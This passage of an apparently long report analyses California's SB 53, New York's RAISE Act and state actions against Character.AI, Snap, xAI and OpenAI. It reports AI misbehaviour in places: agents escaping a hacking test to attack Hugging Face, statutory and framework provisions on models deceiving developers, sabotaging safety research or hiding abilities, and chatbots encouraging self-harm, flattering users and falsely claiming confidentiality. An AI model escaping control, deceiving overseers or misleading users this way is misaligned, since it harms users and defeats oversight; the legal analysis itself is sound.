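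The legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that their reporting was not always consistent or sufficient. It therefore made the frameworks compulsory, but left most of their content to the companies instead of writing a safety standard itself.

### Which companies and risks the law covers

SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion). The count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run, according to the statute's text as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*. Only "large" frontier developers need a framework, and a developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

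A developer that learns to train an equally capable model with less computing power could fall below the threshold. California's Department of Technology must therefore recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether the legislature should update these definitions.

The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model that evades the control of its developer or user. A chatbot encouraging one person's suicide does not fit this definition, so SB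 53 does not cover many of the harms Florida alleges against OpenAI.

### What a company must publish

A framework must cover ten topics, including how the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased model weights, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. But the company only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. The law does not set the thresholds or require outside testing of models. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described the bill as making developers explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks.

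| Duty | Who has it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework, follow it and review it | Large developers | Review at least once a year |
| Publish any material change, with reasons | Large developers | Within 30 days |
| Publish a transparency report on a new model | All frontier developers; large ones must add their risk assessments | By the day of release |
| Send the state a summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
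| Report a critical safety incident to the state | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovering it |
| Alert an authority to an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours |

A company that revises its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days, but it does not have to give advance notice, even if the revision weakens the framework.

SB 53 also bans some materially false or misleading statements. Frontier developers may not make such statements about their models' catastrophic risks or how they manage those risks, and large developers also may not make them about whether they are following their frameworks. Both bans exempt statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

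### Incidents, whistleblowers and fines

The duty to report "critical safety incidents" covers only four kinds of event. The first two are theft of model weights and loss of control of a model, which count only if someone is injured or killed. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This counts even if nobody is injured, but it must happen outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and show materially greater catastrophic risk. The reports go to the Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from public-records requests. From 2027, the office must give the legislature and the governor an annual summary with the companies' names removed.

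The whistleblower section protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger, or a violation of SB 53, to the attorney general, a federal authority, their own managers or a colleague with power to investigate. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticised late amendments that narrowed who qualifies. Other employees must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

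The list of people an employee may safely tell is also short and does not include outside evaluators such as METR. This section therefore might not have protected Tomek Korbak's communications with METR before OpenAI fired him, even though safety was his job.

Only the attorney general can seek fines, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in more than that in a day. The penalty section covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that lies about its models' risks breaks the law but can't be fined under it.

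Violations are also hard to find. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to check whether companies comply and has to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

### A skipped test at Larch

Suppose Larch, the invented chatbot company, now earns $800 million a year and has trained a model above the computing threshold. It promises in its framework that an outside laboratory will test any model capable of serious cyberattacks before release. Larch's own tests show that the new model can carry out such attacks. Larch releases the model on 2 March without the outside test and writes in its transparency report that it "followed our framework in full".

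On the day it released the model, Larch broke its duty to follow its framework. The attorney general does not have to show that any customer read the framework or that the model hurt anyone. Good intentions are no defence to this violation, because the good-faith exception applies only to statements.

The claim of full compliance is a second violation unless Larch honestly and reasonably believed it. This exception might cover an executive who had been wrongly told by the laboratory that the test was complete, but not one who had cancelled the test. The transparency report must also summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, so failing to mention the missing test could be a third violation. If a court found all three violations, the maximum fine would be $3 million. The employee who had arranged the test could report all this to the attorney general, and Larch could not lawfully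 use a confidentiality agreement to prevent that.

Larch might instead delete the promise of an outside test on 1 March, release the model the next day and publish the change with its reasons on 31 March. It would argue that it had complied with the framework in force on 2 March. The attorney general could reply that the published framework still promised the test on that date. The statute does not clearly settle which version counts.

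Under general consumer-protection law, the skipped test alone would not be enough to prove deception. The state would also need a misleading statement that mattered to consumers, and few consumers read transparency reports. If Larch had put the same claim on its sales page and a court counted each misled subscriber as a separate violation, the penalty could run to billions of dollars. A case under SB 53 would be easier to prove, but the fine would be much smaller. SB 53 leaves remedies under other laws intact, so the attorney general could bring both claims.

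### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, within six weeks of the law taking effect. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's Preparedness Framework required. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that this was the first model OpenAI had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring extra safeguards to keep any model with that rating from deceiving its developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

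OpenAI replied that it had complied. In the model's system card, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and conceded that it could be read as requiring the safeguards for every internal deployment of a High-rated model. The company said it had meant to require them only when a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. According to OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability.

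Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and found nothing ambiguous in them. The Midas Project also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. That criticism is fair, because a framework does little to constrain a company that can wait to explain its rules until they become inconvenient.

OpenAI's position has a weakness even on its own reading of the framework. It acknowledged in the system card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. In cybersecurity, it treated the model as High because it could not rule that level out. It did not apply the same caution to autonomy, although parts of the card suggested that the model was becoming more autonomous. Testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress after tens of hours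 of analysis.

Some of the evidence favours OpenAI. The model solved none of the challenges in one outside test of long, multi-stage attacks, and Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found low rates of deceptive behaviour. OpenAI was also monitoring its staff's use of the model. However, this monitoring reviews activity after the fact, and OpenAI wrote that it would not adequately protect against the risks of internal deployment.

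The Midas Project probably has the better argument that OpenAI did not follow its framework. If OpenAI's reading of the framework was reasonable, the good-faith exception could still protect its statements that it had complied, but the exception would not excuse a failure to follow the framework. A court would therefore have to decide what the disputed words required. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public penalty had followed by early December 2026.

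### A cyberattack below the reporting threshold

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face exposed a different gap, in SB 53's reporting requirement. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. At a state hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law. The public learned about it from OpenAI and outside investigators.

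Snow's answer is easy to understand for three of the four kinds of incident, because nobody was reported hurt and the damage was well below $1 billion. The fourth kind is harder to dismiss, because the agents had escaped from a test of their hacking skills, which was not obviously designed to provoke deception. Lawyers could disagree about whether the agents deceived OpenAI itself and whether the escape showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Institute for Law & AI found it "far from clear" whether the attack was reportable under California's law or similar ones in New York and Illinois.

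California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI for more information about its models' security and risks, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack in November, but under laws other than SB 53.

OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. With a lower reporting threshold, officials could receive many reports of minor failures. But a threshold that leaves out an attack by hundreds of AI agents on another company's servers deprives the state of the early warnings the law was meant to provide.

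### The incentive to write vague frameworks

The main objection to SB 53 is that it penalises companies for making specific promises. A company that promises only "appropriate" testing probably cannot break that promise, as it could if it had promised an outside test. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Mowshowitz accused OpenAI of violating the law but also complained that the company would be punished for making good commitments and being honest about not meeting them.

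In May 2026, OpenAI announced the Frontier Governance Framework, which it names as its framework under SB 53 (OpenAI, 2026). It covers some of the same subjects as OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, so a reader can compare the promises OpenAI made under the law with its voluntary ones.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a dangerous model | Not at the High level until OpenAI has sufficiently minimised the risks | Not if the remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels |
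| Developing a model at the highest danger level | Safeguards required during development, whatever the release plans | May continue if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Outside experts | "We engage with" them | "We may solicit" their input |

The legal document is looser on each of these points. It describes three tiers of dangerous ability in some detail, for example a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. But it does not tie particular safeguards to each tier, and it has no counterpart to the rule in dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI writes that it designed the document to meet "baseline legal requirements", and promises to publish changes within 30 days, the longest delay SB 53 allows.

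This supports the objection but does not prove that the law caused the vagueness. OpenAI also wrote the document to satisfy a European code of practice, and critics had called the April 2025 framework weak months before Newsom signed SB 53. The fines are small, too. Mowshowitz wrote that he would not delay a release by even a day to avoid paying millions. If the fines would not change a release date, they are unlikely to be the only reason for cautious drafting, although a company's lawyers may worry more about a public finding that it broke the law.

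OpenAI has not dropped its stricter document either. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some internal work on its forthcoming Astra model after the model reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks. The evidence therefore fits a narrower version of the objection. SB 53 seems to encourage companies to keep their more demanding promises out of the document the state can most easily enforce.

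Keeping a voluntary framework separate from the legally required one may not protect a company completely. SB 53's ban on false statements covers everything a frontier developer says about how it manages catastrophic risk, so it would apply if OpenAI falsely claimed to have followed its Preparedness Framework. The attorney general could also argue that this voluntary document is itself a "frontier AI framework", since the law defines that term by a document's contents rather than its name. OpenAI would answer that it has clearly identified a different document as the one it must follow.

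Minimum standards for what a framework must contain would address the problem more directly. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists the required level of detail among the choices California still has to make. But overly detailed standards could force companies to keep using obsolete tests.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York may set such standards first. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it. In an accompanying memo, she objected that the act imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

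The amendments bring the act close to SB 53. Large frontier developers will have to publish a framework and follow it, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, identifies differences between the two laws in incident response, penalties, regulatory oversight and the information companies must disclose about their owners.

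New York and California oversee frameworks differently, which matters most when a framework is vague. California's attorney general can generally act only after a company has broken a promise it chose to make. New York gives its Department of Financial Services, where a new office will handle frontier AI, broad powers to write and enforce rules, and the department may be able to specify in advance what makes a promise useful. Companies would have a practical reason to write one framework that satisfies both states, so demanding rules in New York could also lead them to make more precise promises that California can enforce. Federal legislation could still override both laws.

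Bonta is seeking stronger powers in California too. In December 2026, he and a state senator introduced a bill that would tighten the state's AI rules and set "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

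## Earlier state actions: Pieces Technologies, Character.AI and xAI

State attorneys general acted against AI companies without waiting for laws such as SB 53. Before Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, they had used consumer-protection and other existing laws against a maker of hospital software, two chatbot services and an image generator. Some sued or settled, while others only wrote letters, which do not bind a company.

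| Action | Form | What it required of the company at once |
|---|---|---|
| Texas and Pieces Technologies, September 2024 | Settlement | Define its accuracy figures or have an auditor support them |
| Utah and Snap, June 2025 | Lawsuit | Answer the claims in court |
| More than 40 attorneys general and AI companies, August and December 2025 | Letters | Nothing |
| Kentucky and Character.AI, January 2026 | Lawsuit | Answer the claims in court |
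| California and xAI, January 2026 | Investigation and cease-and-desist letter | Nothing beyond what the law already required |
| 40 attorneys general and Character.AI, October 2026 | Notice in a bankruptcy case | Nothing, though the states reserved the right to object to a sale |

### An error rate for hospital notes

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that summarises patients' condition and treatment for hospital staff. According to the Texas Attorney General, at least four major Texas hospitals were giving it patient data in real time. Pieces advertised low rates of hallucination, meaning false or misleading output. It claimed a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000, which is the same figure, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper (2024).

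Texas investigated and concluded that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. Such deception would violate the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act.

Numerical safety claims are the easiest kind to test, provided their terms are defined. Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. If the advertised rate counts summaries, fewer than 54 of them contained a severe hallucination. If it counts individual statements, the same rate allows more than a thousand severe hallucinations, assuming, for illustration, 20 statements per summary. Testing the rate also requires deciding which errors are severe and whether to include those that a doctor corrected before signing the note.

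Once those questions were settled, an auditor could check the claim by sampling. To be 95% confident that the rate of severe errors was below 1 in 100,000, the auditor would have to read about 300,000 summaries and find none. Finding none in 3,000 summaries would support only a claim that the rate was below about 1 in 1,000.

The settlement requires Pieces to disclose clearly what its metrics mean or have an outside auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Pieces could therefore keep advertising a very low error rate if the figure was true and the company explained it. Pieces admitted no wrongdoing and paid no fine, although the statute allows up to $10,000 per violation. It told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the attorney general's press release misrepresented the agreement, but no court ruled on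 the dispute.

The agreement still has legal force as an "assurance of voluntary compliance", which the parties filed in court. It lasts five years, though Pieces can ask Texas to end it after one. Under Section 17.58 of the Texas Business and Commerce Code, a breach is enough to prove a violation of the statute unless the company can rebut it. Texas can also reopen the matter at any time.

### Kentucky's suit against Character.AI

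Kentucky has a harder task because Character.AI's safety claims did not include a number. Character.AI is an app where users talk to AI characters modelled on celebrities, cartoon figures and much else. Kentucky sued the app's owner, Character Technologies, and the two founders on 8 January 2026. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the case as the first a state had brought over harm from a chatbot.

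The Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) quotes nearly three years of reassuring statements from Character.AI. In January 2023, co-founder Noam Shazeer predicted that the app would be "helpful to people who are lonely or depressed". In early 2024, the company wrote on its website that the product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others", and listed prohibited content, including anything that glorified self-harm. In October 2025, chief executive Karandeep Anand spoke of the need to keep building "the safest AI platform on the planet for entertainment purposes".

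Kentucky contrasts these statements with what children could find on the app. Until late 2025, Character.AI relied on whatever birthdate a user typed in. A chatbot encouraged extreme dieting when a reporter used an account with a stated age of 16, and the app's warning appeared only after the harmful exchange and did not end the conversation. Kentucky also relies on a *60 Minutes* report that a 13-year-old girl who later died by suicide had told the app's chatbots of her intention 55 times, and that the app never alerted her parents. After the company announced new limits for minors, the programme's researchers got into the app with a false age and clicked past a suicide-help message.

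Some of the quoted statements are weak support for a deception claim, because Shazeer was making a prediction and Anand was describing an ambition. The list of forbidden content is closer to a statement of fact, but a company can forbid content without catching all of it.

Kentucky's argument about omissions may be stronger. The state alleges that Character.AI never told consumers that its chatbots would hold sexual conversations, encourage self-harm or insist that they were real people. A parent who reads that children's safety is a "top priority" could reasonably assume that the company has such dangers under control, which would make its silence about them misleading.

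To collect penalties, Kentucky must also show that the violations were wilful. It alleges that the founders knew the risks from their previous jobs at Google, which had declined to release similar chatbots. According to the complaint, Shazeer acknowledged that Google considered the technology "too dangerous to release". His wording is milder in the April 2023 interview that Kentucky quotes. He said that large companies "have concerns around launching products that can say anything", and that he wanted to build the app and "launch as fast as we can". These remarks are evidence of haste, but not clearly of an intention to mislead. The chats and internal figures that Kentucky blacked out in the public version of the complaint may contain stronger evidence.

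The state's main claim against Character.AI is under the Kentucky Consumer Protection Act, which allows penalties of up to $2,000 for each wilful violation. Kentucky also sues under its data-protection law (Swift, 2026, *Kentucky suit against Character.AI is first state-level case over chatbots in US*). The company replied that it would continue to defend its technology and its "commitment to user safety" (WKMS, 2026). Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the allegations as of early December (*Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows*, 2026).

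### The states in Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. The company attributed the filing to high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware*, 2026). Bankruptcy generally does not stop a state from pursuing a consumer-protection suit, but the state cannot collect a penalty from the company outside the bankruptcy process.

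Kentucky may collect little of any penalty it wins. Its attorney general says that tens of thousands of people in the state actively use the app. If a court counted one violation for each of 20,000 users, the maximum penalty would be $40 million. The winning bids for the company's assets totaled just over $52 million, and many other creditors have claims on that money.

Two days after the filing, 40 attorneys general, including Kentucky's, notified the bankruptcy court that any sale had to address children's safety and users' privacy, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). Only Kentucky's attorney general had sued. Pennsylvania's medical board had brought a separate action in May, alleging that one character claimed to be a licensed doctor. A claim to hold a licence is easier to check than a claim about safety, because a licence either exists or does not. Several other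 states had been investigating since a family filed a wrongful-death suit in 2024. They had found possible violations and negotiated with the company over a remedy, but "could not reach agreement" before the bankruptcy.

The states wanted any buyer to check ages with something better than a typed birthdate, remove characters that posed as therapists, doctors or lawyers, and let users delete their data before a sale. The draft sale contract left out all nine of their conditions, according to Rijo (2026), *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*.

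The data include private chats from more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of which belong to people who gave an age under 18. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, recounts a test by two consumer groups in which a chatbot posing as a therapist said, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." That assurance is specific and false, since the company stored the chats and then offered them for sale. The company could argue that no reasonable adult would take a line generated by software playing a character as a statement of company policy, but that argument is weaker when the user is a child.

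The attorneys general say that the sale conflicts with the company's statements that it would not sell users' personal information, according to Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. But Bot Mutiny reads the privacy policy as allowing such a transfer. At the states' urging, the court ordered the appointment of an ombudsman to examine how a sale would affect users' privacy.

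On 2 December the company named the winning bidders in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million for the app, its brand and its models, and Disney bid $20 million for a licence to some of the technology and for certain legal claims. Colin Adams, now the seller's chief executive, said the new owner was committed to upholding the platform's safety standards. The attorneys general had warned in October that the ban on open-ended chat for minors was voluntary and a purchaser could reverse it.

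### Utah and Snap's My AI

Utah sued over a chatbot, Snapchat's My AI, six months before Kentucky did, but as part of a wider case about the social network. Utah's attorney general and its Division of Consumer Protection sued Snapchat's owner, Snap, on 30 June 2025, alleging that it had designed the app to addict children and had misled parents about the app's safety and the resources the company devoted to protecting users. Snap replied that it had "no higher priority than the safety of Snapchatters" and had built in safety features "from the start", according to the Utah radio station KPCW (2025).

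According to News From The States, which reported on an unredacted version of the complaint, the state alleges that senior engineering managers called the launch of My AI "reckless" in internal messages because of insufficient testing. Other employees allegedly warned that the chatbot "can be tricked into saying just about anything". State investigators also ran test accounts with stated ages of 13 and 15.

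Such messages could be powerful evidence because they show what Snap's own staff thought of the testing while the company was reassuring parents. But an engineer who calls a launch reckless may be overcautious, and Utah still has to connect My AI to a particular statement that misled people. "No higher priority" on its own sounds much like puffery.

Utah relies on its consumer-protection law and the Utah Consumer Privacy Act, which no state official had used in a lawsuit before, according to the Utah Department of Commerce (2025). Snap filed its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) in federal court eleven days before Utah sued, seeking an order against the same state officials. Utah's claims about My AI remain allegations.

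### Sexual images made with Grok

California's dispute with xAI concerns images made with Grok, the company's chatbot and image generator, and does not depend on a promise the company made. Around New Year 2026, news organisations reported that people were using Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexual images. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation on 14 January and sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter two days later.

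According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026), Bonta demanded that xAI stop creating sexual images of minors or of people who had not consented, stop helping others create or publish such images, and confirm within five days what steps it was taking. He relied on a civil statute about digitally made sexual images, criminal laws including the ban on child sexual abuse material, and the state's Unfair Competition Law. The last covers unlawful business practices as well as deceptive ones, so California can use it against a company that breaks another law without misleading anyone.

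A deception claim would fit this case poorly. xAI openly marketed a "spicy mode" that generates explicit content, so its customers would struggle to argue that it hid what Grok could do. The main victims are the people in the photographs, who may never have used Grok or read anything xAI published. California could add a deception claim if xAI had told the public that Grok would not produce such images.

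Bonta's announcement refers to an analysis of 20,000 images that Grok generated between Christmas and New Year. More than half showed people in minimal clothing, some of whom appeared to be children. The figure indicates scale but not the number of violations, because a picture of an adult in a swimsuit is not necessarily illegal. Bonta called the reported material "potentially illegal" at one point and illegal at another.

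A cease-and-desist letter states an official's view of the law, but only a court can order a company to comply. The letter would still make it harder for xAI to tell a judge later that it had not known about the problem. In the same month, 35 attorneys general sent xAI a joint letter that described some of Grok's explicit behaviour as "a feature, not a bug", according to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*. They asked how xAI would prevent new images, remove existing ones, act against users who had made illegal content, and let people on the social network X control whether Grok could edit their posts.

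### The letters of August and December 2025

Attorneys general had sent two broader warnings the year before, neither of which carried a penalty. In August 2025, more than 40 of them wrote to AI companies about protecting children. In December, 42 wrote to more than a dozen technology companies, asking for stronger safeguards against delusional outputs and "sycophancy", a chatbot's tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

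After the August letter, Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, met OpenAI and wrote separately to its board. *Too Much Chatter?* (Singer, Stempson and colleagues, 2025) reports that they reminded the board that its plan to restructure the company was "subject to review" by their offices. That review gave them more leverage to ask for better safety measures, because OpenAI needed a favorable outcome.

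Several companies changed course in the following months. In late October 2025, Character.AI announced it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation* reported that Meta had also barred minors from its AI characters by February 2026, and that Google and Character.AI had settled private suits in January. The attorneys general also changed their approach, and Kentucky sued a month after the December letter. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) reported that some companies were revising their policies to prepare for investigations.

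It is hard to know how much of this the letters caused, because the companies also faced critical press coverage and lawsuits from bereaved families at the time. Character.AI's earlier behaviour suggests that litigation mattered at least as much. On 22 October 2024, the day a mother filed the first wrongful-death suit against it, the company announced changes to its models for minors and a pop-up directing users to a suicide-prevention line. The first letter came ten months later.

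## Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and the nine state suits that followed

Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. Attorney General James Uthmeier announced an investigation on 9 April 2026 (Fabbro, 2026, *Florida AG Says Launched An Investigation Into OpenAI, ChatGPT*). On 1 June, he filed an 83-page complaint against five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman in the circuit court of Highlands County. Nine more states had sued OpenAI by the end of October.

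### OpenAI's claims and Florida's evidence

According to Orlando Weekly, Florida's complaint opens with a screenshot of OpenAI's parental controls page, which reads "Built with safety in mind", and the state's first words are "Not so."

The Florida Attorney General quotes OpenAI's claims about ChatGPT's safety and competence. The most specific safety claim appears in a LinkedIn post headed "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". The competence claims come from advertisements that showed ChatGPT setting prices and diagnosing mechanical problems for a family tamale business, and from social media posts that promoted it for managing health care.

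To rebut claims that ChatGPT is competent, Florida cites a BBC and NPR study, which it says found errors in about 45% of chatbots' answers on world events. That figure covers several chatbots, not just ChatGPT. Florida also cites court fines against lawyers who relied on cases ChatGPT had invented, and a medical study in which people using AI got the diagnosis wrong as often as people without it. The medical result undercuts advertising that presents ChatGPT as a medical aid, but it does not show that ChatGPT made anyone's judgment worse.

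Researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, posed as teenagers, and ChatGPT typically gave them a brief warning followed by detailed plans for drug use, restrictive diets or self-injury. Florida describes the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine after long conversations with ChatGPT. It also describes the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, which killed two people and injured six. According to Florida, the student accused of the shooting had asked ChatGPT how many victims would bring him notoriety and when the student union was busiest.

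Florida also alleges that the free version of ChatGPT had no age check, and that the parental controls OpenAI introduced in September 2025 worked only if a family chose to link its accounts. These allegations directly challenge "safe by default", because a protection for teenagers cannot work by default unless OpenAI can recognise them.

### Documents, testimony and press reports

Florida claims personal knowledge only of the defendants' public statements. It makes every other allegation "upon information and belief", which means it believes the allegation but does not claim first-hand knowledge of it. None of the complaint's 128 footnotes cites a document the state obtained from OpenAI.

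| Type of source | What Florida uses it to show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's publications and advertisements | What the company told the public and some of what it knew | A published warning is also a disclosure |
| Testimony and exhibits from other cases | Altman's dealings with the board, executives' interest in profit | Little of it concerns customers |
| Academic and advocacy studies | Errors, dependence and dangerous advice | Several test many chatbots together |
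| Complaints in private lawsuits | Conversations before suicides and the university shooting | No court has tested them |
| Journalism | Internal disputes over safety | Many sources are anonymous or second-hand |

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 could help either side. In it, OpenAI wrote that the model might respond to unsafe requests by "giving advice on committing crimes". Florida uses this to show that OpenAI knew of the danger, but the company can reply that it told the public. That reply works better against a claim of concealment than against a claim about advertising, because few parents read technical reports. OpenAI's April 2025 post on sycophancy is harder for the company to explain, because it conceded there that GPT-4o had given answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous".

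The studies vary in quality. In one from the MIT Media Lab, people who spent more time with ChatGPT over four weeks were lonelier and socialised less. But lonely people may use chatbots more, so the result does not show that ChatGPT caused the loneliness.

Florida has better evidence about the university shooting than the lawsuit by a victim's widow that it cites in its footnotes. State prosecutors had already reviewed the suspect's conversations with ChatGPT and opened a criminal investigation, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The state could present those conversations to a jury.

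### The ten counts

The first four counts rely on Florida's consumer-protection statute. Most of the others are common-law claims, which come from court decisions rather than legislation.

| Count | Claim | Does it need a misleading statement or omission? |
|---|---|---|
| I | Unfair and immoral practices | No |
| II | Unconscionable practices | No |
| III | Deceptive practices | Yes |
| IV | Unfair collection of children's data | No |
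| V and VI | Negligence and gross negligence | No |
| VII | Defective design | No |
| VIII | Failure to warn | Silence about a danger is enough |
| IX | Fraudulent misrepresentation | Yes, and consumers must have relied on it |
| X | Public nuisance | No |

Count II looks weak on Florida's own account of the law. Florida writes that an unconscionable bargain requires both a lack of meaningful choice and terms that unreasonably favour one side. It alleges that users must take or leave OpenAI's terms, but identifies no unreasonable term. Instead, it repeats allegations from other counts that OpenAI misled people about safety and left out safeguards.

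Count IV uses the standard in the federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA). That law requires a company to notify parents and get their consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, if the company's service is directed to children or the company actually knows the user is under 13. Florida argues that OpenAI must know because the press has widely reported that children use ChatGPT. OpenAI could answer that knowing some users are children is different from knowing that a particular user is a child.

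To support its design claim, Florida has to describe a safer alternative. It proposes a chatbot without "the harm-causing features" and says OpenAI should have listened to its scientists and kept its safety teams. Keeping a safety team is a company practice, not a product design. A specific change to the chatbot, such as ending a conversation when a user describes a plan for suicide, would give a jury something to compare with the product OpenAI released.

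Count X is a claim of public nuisance, which is an unreasonable interference with a right the public shares. A court can order the defendant to stop it. Florida defines a nuisance as "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health". Cars and alcohol would also fit that definition, so the court will probably want a narrower one.

### The deception count

In its deception count (paragraphs 204 to 218), Florida alleges that OpenAI deceptively assured consumers that ChatGPT is safe, can handle complex tasks and undergoes adequate safety testing. It also claims that the chatbot's imitation of human traits and OpenAI's failure to warn of the dangers, particularly to children, are deceptive. Florida alleges that OpenAI knew or should have known that consumers would be misled.

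Florida treats a sentence on OpenAI's website that calls safety "core to our mission" as an assurance that ChatGPT is safe. The weak point is that the sentence describes OpenAI's mission rather than ChatGPT. On the same page, OpenAI defines safety as enabling AI's benefits "by mitigating the negative [impacts]". Mitigating harm means reducing it, so the sentence can be true of a product that still hurts people. Florida's case is stronger if the court reads the sentence together with "Built with safety in mind" and the post about teenagers, because a parent could reasonably take all three as a claim about ChatGPT itself.

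The claim about testing has a different problem. Florida describes the one-week evaluation of GPT-4o at length, but in its section on OpenAI's marketing it quotes no statement telling consumers that the testing was adequate. It mentions the Preparedness Framework, which required extensive evaluation, but that document is for specialists. A court needs a specific statement before it can decide whether OpenAI said something false. Florida may be able to find one in the material OpenAI published when it launched each model.

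Florida also quotes Altman saying at a TED conference in April 2025 that OpenAI learned to build safe systems by "deploying them to the world" while "the stakes are relatively low". Florida presents this as recklessness, and the remark suggests that OpenAI was learning about some dangers from its customers. But Altman said it in public, which makes it harder to argue that OpenAI hid the practice.

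Florida objects to ChatGPT's human-like language, starting with its use of the word "I". Most adults know that ChatGPT is software, so the pronoun alone will mislead few of them. Allan Brooks's experience is better evidence. ChatGPT convinced Brooks, who had not finished high school, that he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory, and he bought a paid subscription that it recommended for developing the theory. When he asked whether the theory was real, ChatGPT replied, "No, I'm not role-playing". That answer was a specific falsehood given to a paying customer, but the court would still have to decide whether a chatbot's answer counts as a representation by the company that runs it.

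Count IX, fraud, covers some of the same statements but is harder to prove, because Florida must show that consumers relied on them. Florida asserts this reliance in one sentence and does not name any Florida child who was harmed after a parent read one of OpenAI's safety claims.

### The personal claims against Altman

Nine of the ten counts, all except fraud, name Altman as well as the companies. Because a chief executive is not automatically liable for everything a company does, Florida alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production, pushed GPT-4o out without enough safety review, and approved the conduct that harmed users.

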